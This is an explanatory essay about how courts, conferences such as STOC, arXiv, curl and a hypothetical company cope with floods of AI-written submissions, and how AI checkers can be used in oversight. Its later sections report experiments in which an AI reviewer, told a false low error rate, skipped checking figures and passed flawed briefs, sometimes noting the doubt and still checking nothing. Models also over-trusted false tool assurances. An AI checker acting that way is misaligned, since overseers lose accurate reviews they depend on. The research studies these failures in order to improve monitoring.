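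Courts have also had to deal with convincing documents that took little effort to write. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that the French researcher Damien Charlotin has found 2,334 cases involving AI-invented material. The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI tools and doesn't consider the total very high.

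But the database includes only cases in which a court noticed the problem, so a falling count could also mean that the remaining errors are harder to notice. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes several such errors. A brief may cite a real case for a point it doesn't make, rely on a decision that a higher court has set aside, or concede something the client didn't need to give up. Searching for the case name exposes none of these. Better tools probably explain much of the fall, but the count can't show whether briefs have become more reliable overall.

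Science has the same problem on a larger scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 invented references. Journals and preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review, caught only a fraction of them.

### Who each defence shuts out

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in each of the previous two years. For 2027, its committee expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more if it did nothing. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Another conference, ICLR, had gone from 20,000 submissions to 60,000 in a year. STOC's committee adopted several new rules, but STOC's public list still shows 1,665 papers, about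 17 for each of the committee's 99 members.

One of the rules limits each author to five papers. AISTATS, a machine-learning conference, has a similar limit of 12, and curl now lets each contributor have only two proposed code changes open at once. Quotas restrain the busiest submitters, but they can't stop thousands of people from each sending one paper. They also shut out productive people who do good work. A student could lose a chance to submit because an adviser's name is already on five other papers.

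Another approach is to make submitting take more work. STOC requires a video in which an author explains the paper, and treats the paper as withdrawn if no video arrives. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the videos should last 20 to 30 minutes and show at least one author presenting in person. For 1,665 papers, that would come to at least 555 hours of video, but the extra work falls on the authors because reviewers don't have to watch. A talk is also better evidence of understanding than a well-written paper, since AI may help with the slides but can't give the presentation.

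Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. This could shut out nervous speakers and people who are less fluent in English, even if their proofs are excellent. Authors can ask for an exception, but they have to know they need one. When curl stopped paying rewards, it made careless reporting less profitable, but it also shut out careful researchers who needed the money.

Institutions can also require people to risk their reputations. STOC posts every submission publicly and no longer hides authors' names from reviewers. Under its call for papers, every listed author must be human and is responsible for the paper. Showing names puts newcomers at a disadvantage, because hiding them protected newcomers from reviewers who favour famous authors. The preprint server arXiv relies on the reputation of others. It has long required many new authors to find an established one to endorse them,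 and in October 2025 it announced that its computer science section would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them. That rule keeps out a good survey by someone who can't wait months for a decision.

Threats to reputation only deter people who have a reputation to protect. Judges can fine lawyers and refer them for professional discipline, but Hicks notes that most decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. Only a little over 800 involve lawyers. People who can't afford a lawyer have no law licence to lose, and they may not know that chatbots invent cases.

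Automated screening is the defence that takes an institution the least effort. A free tool from the Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records, compares the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in its database and flags any it can't find. A flagged case may still be real, so a court that rejected briefs automatically would shut out honest people whose sources are missing from the database. Screening is safer if submitters use it first. STOC's *Experimental Program* offered authors AI feedback on their papers before the submission deadline for the 2026 conference, so they could fix mistakes without anyone being excluded.

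Curl has also tried temporarily refusing vulnerability reports and recruiting more checkers. It accepted no reports in July (Stenberg, *curl summer of bliss*, 2026), which gave the team a rest but shut out anyone who had found a serious flaw. Since 26 October, it has required people to report low- and medium-severity problems in public so that volunteers can help assess them. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw (*Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, 2026). Public reporting also doesn't reduce the work per report. When another 25 findings from Anthropic's scanner arrived in early December, the team postponed them all until after its next release, according to Stenberg.

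### AI checkers are sources too

A company that is short of engineers could have another model read all 1,000 reports. Suppose this checker flags 80 percent of the defective reports and 5 percent of the sound ones. It then flags 16 of the 20 defective reports and 49 of the 980 sound ones, 65 in all. If the engineers check 40 of those, they catch about 9.8 defects a day, compared with 0.8 when they choose at random. If the number of reports doubles, the checker flags 130, but the engineers can still check only 40, so they catch about 9.8 defects and miss about 30.

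An AI checker's verdict that a report is sound is itself testimony, so an overseer needs to know how the checker reached it. Lijo shows that a checker may not look at the evidence at all. In the experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs, each containing nine figures about three companies, and could look up each figure in the companies' official filings. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes spent and each missed error as ten hours lost. By that count, looking up all nine figures would save time on average if more than 4.5 percent of briefs contained an error.

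When the reviewer had the true error rate, it mostly acted as this arithmetic suggests. At a rate of 2 percent, it looked nothing up in three out of four reviews, and at 10 percent or more, it checked all nine figures in every review. Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 briefs, 30 percent of which contained a wrong figure, but told it in the instructions that the rate was 3 percent. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of the 40 reviews. It missed nine of the 12 wrong figures, so 22.5 percent of all the briefs passed with an error. It missed none when it had the true rate.

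In this part of the experiment, the reviewer corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the error. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer wrote that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

Lijo tested only one reviewer model, with planted errors and with costs written into its instructions, so other checkers may behave differently. But the result is a clear reason to be careful with source grades, because an AI checker that a company gives an outdated A for the agent may skip checks it should make. It is safer to leave the grade out and set the amount of checking directly. When Lijo's reviewer had no information about the model that wrote the briefs, it looked up every line.

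AI checkers can also rely too heavily on other software. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked models to find security flaws in code, using notes from a program that analyses code automatically. Each flawed piece of code also had a repaired version. Some of the notes were wrong, either listing a missing safety check as present in the flawed version or listing the check as missing from the repaired one. The study covered 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits.

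False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same code. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and the models disputed them far more often than false assurances. This is probably because a model can check for the problem an alarm describes but has less reason to keep looking after an assurance. If so, assurances like claim 5, that no other component is affected, are the most dangerous statements to pass from the agent to its checker.

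Telling models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. The most promising wording raised accuracy by 18 points at first, then failed when Liu and Gao tried it on new code. It worked better to have the model check each note against the code in a separate step and then show it which notes were false. This raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the assurances were false. A second model gained about half as much, which was not statistically significant.

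The company can do the same by having its AI checker test each of the agent's claims separately before it judges the whole repair. The company should also require the checker, like the agent, to log what it opens. Engineers still need to check a random sample of the reports the AI checker passes. In the example, the checker passes four defective reports a day, and engineers will never see them if they read only the flagged ones.

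### Slowing the agents down

Unlike STOC and curl, the company controls how many reports it receives. If it released only the 50 repairs its engineers check each day, an average of one would be defective before the check, and only 0.2 defects a day would reach customers. But it would hold back the other 950 repairs each day, 931 of them sound.

A compromise is to base the limit on how much damage a change could do. The company could let agents release small changes that are easy to undo, with random checks afterwards, and hold every repair to order handling until an engineer has read it. It should start no more of those repairs each day than its engineers can check. Otherwise the queue will grow, and the engineers will be under pressure to approve repairs without reading them properly. A quota on software doesn't shut out any people, though customers may wait longer for a repair.
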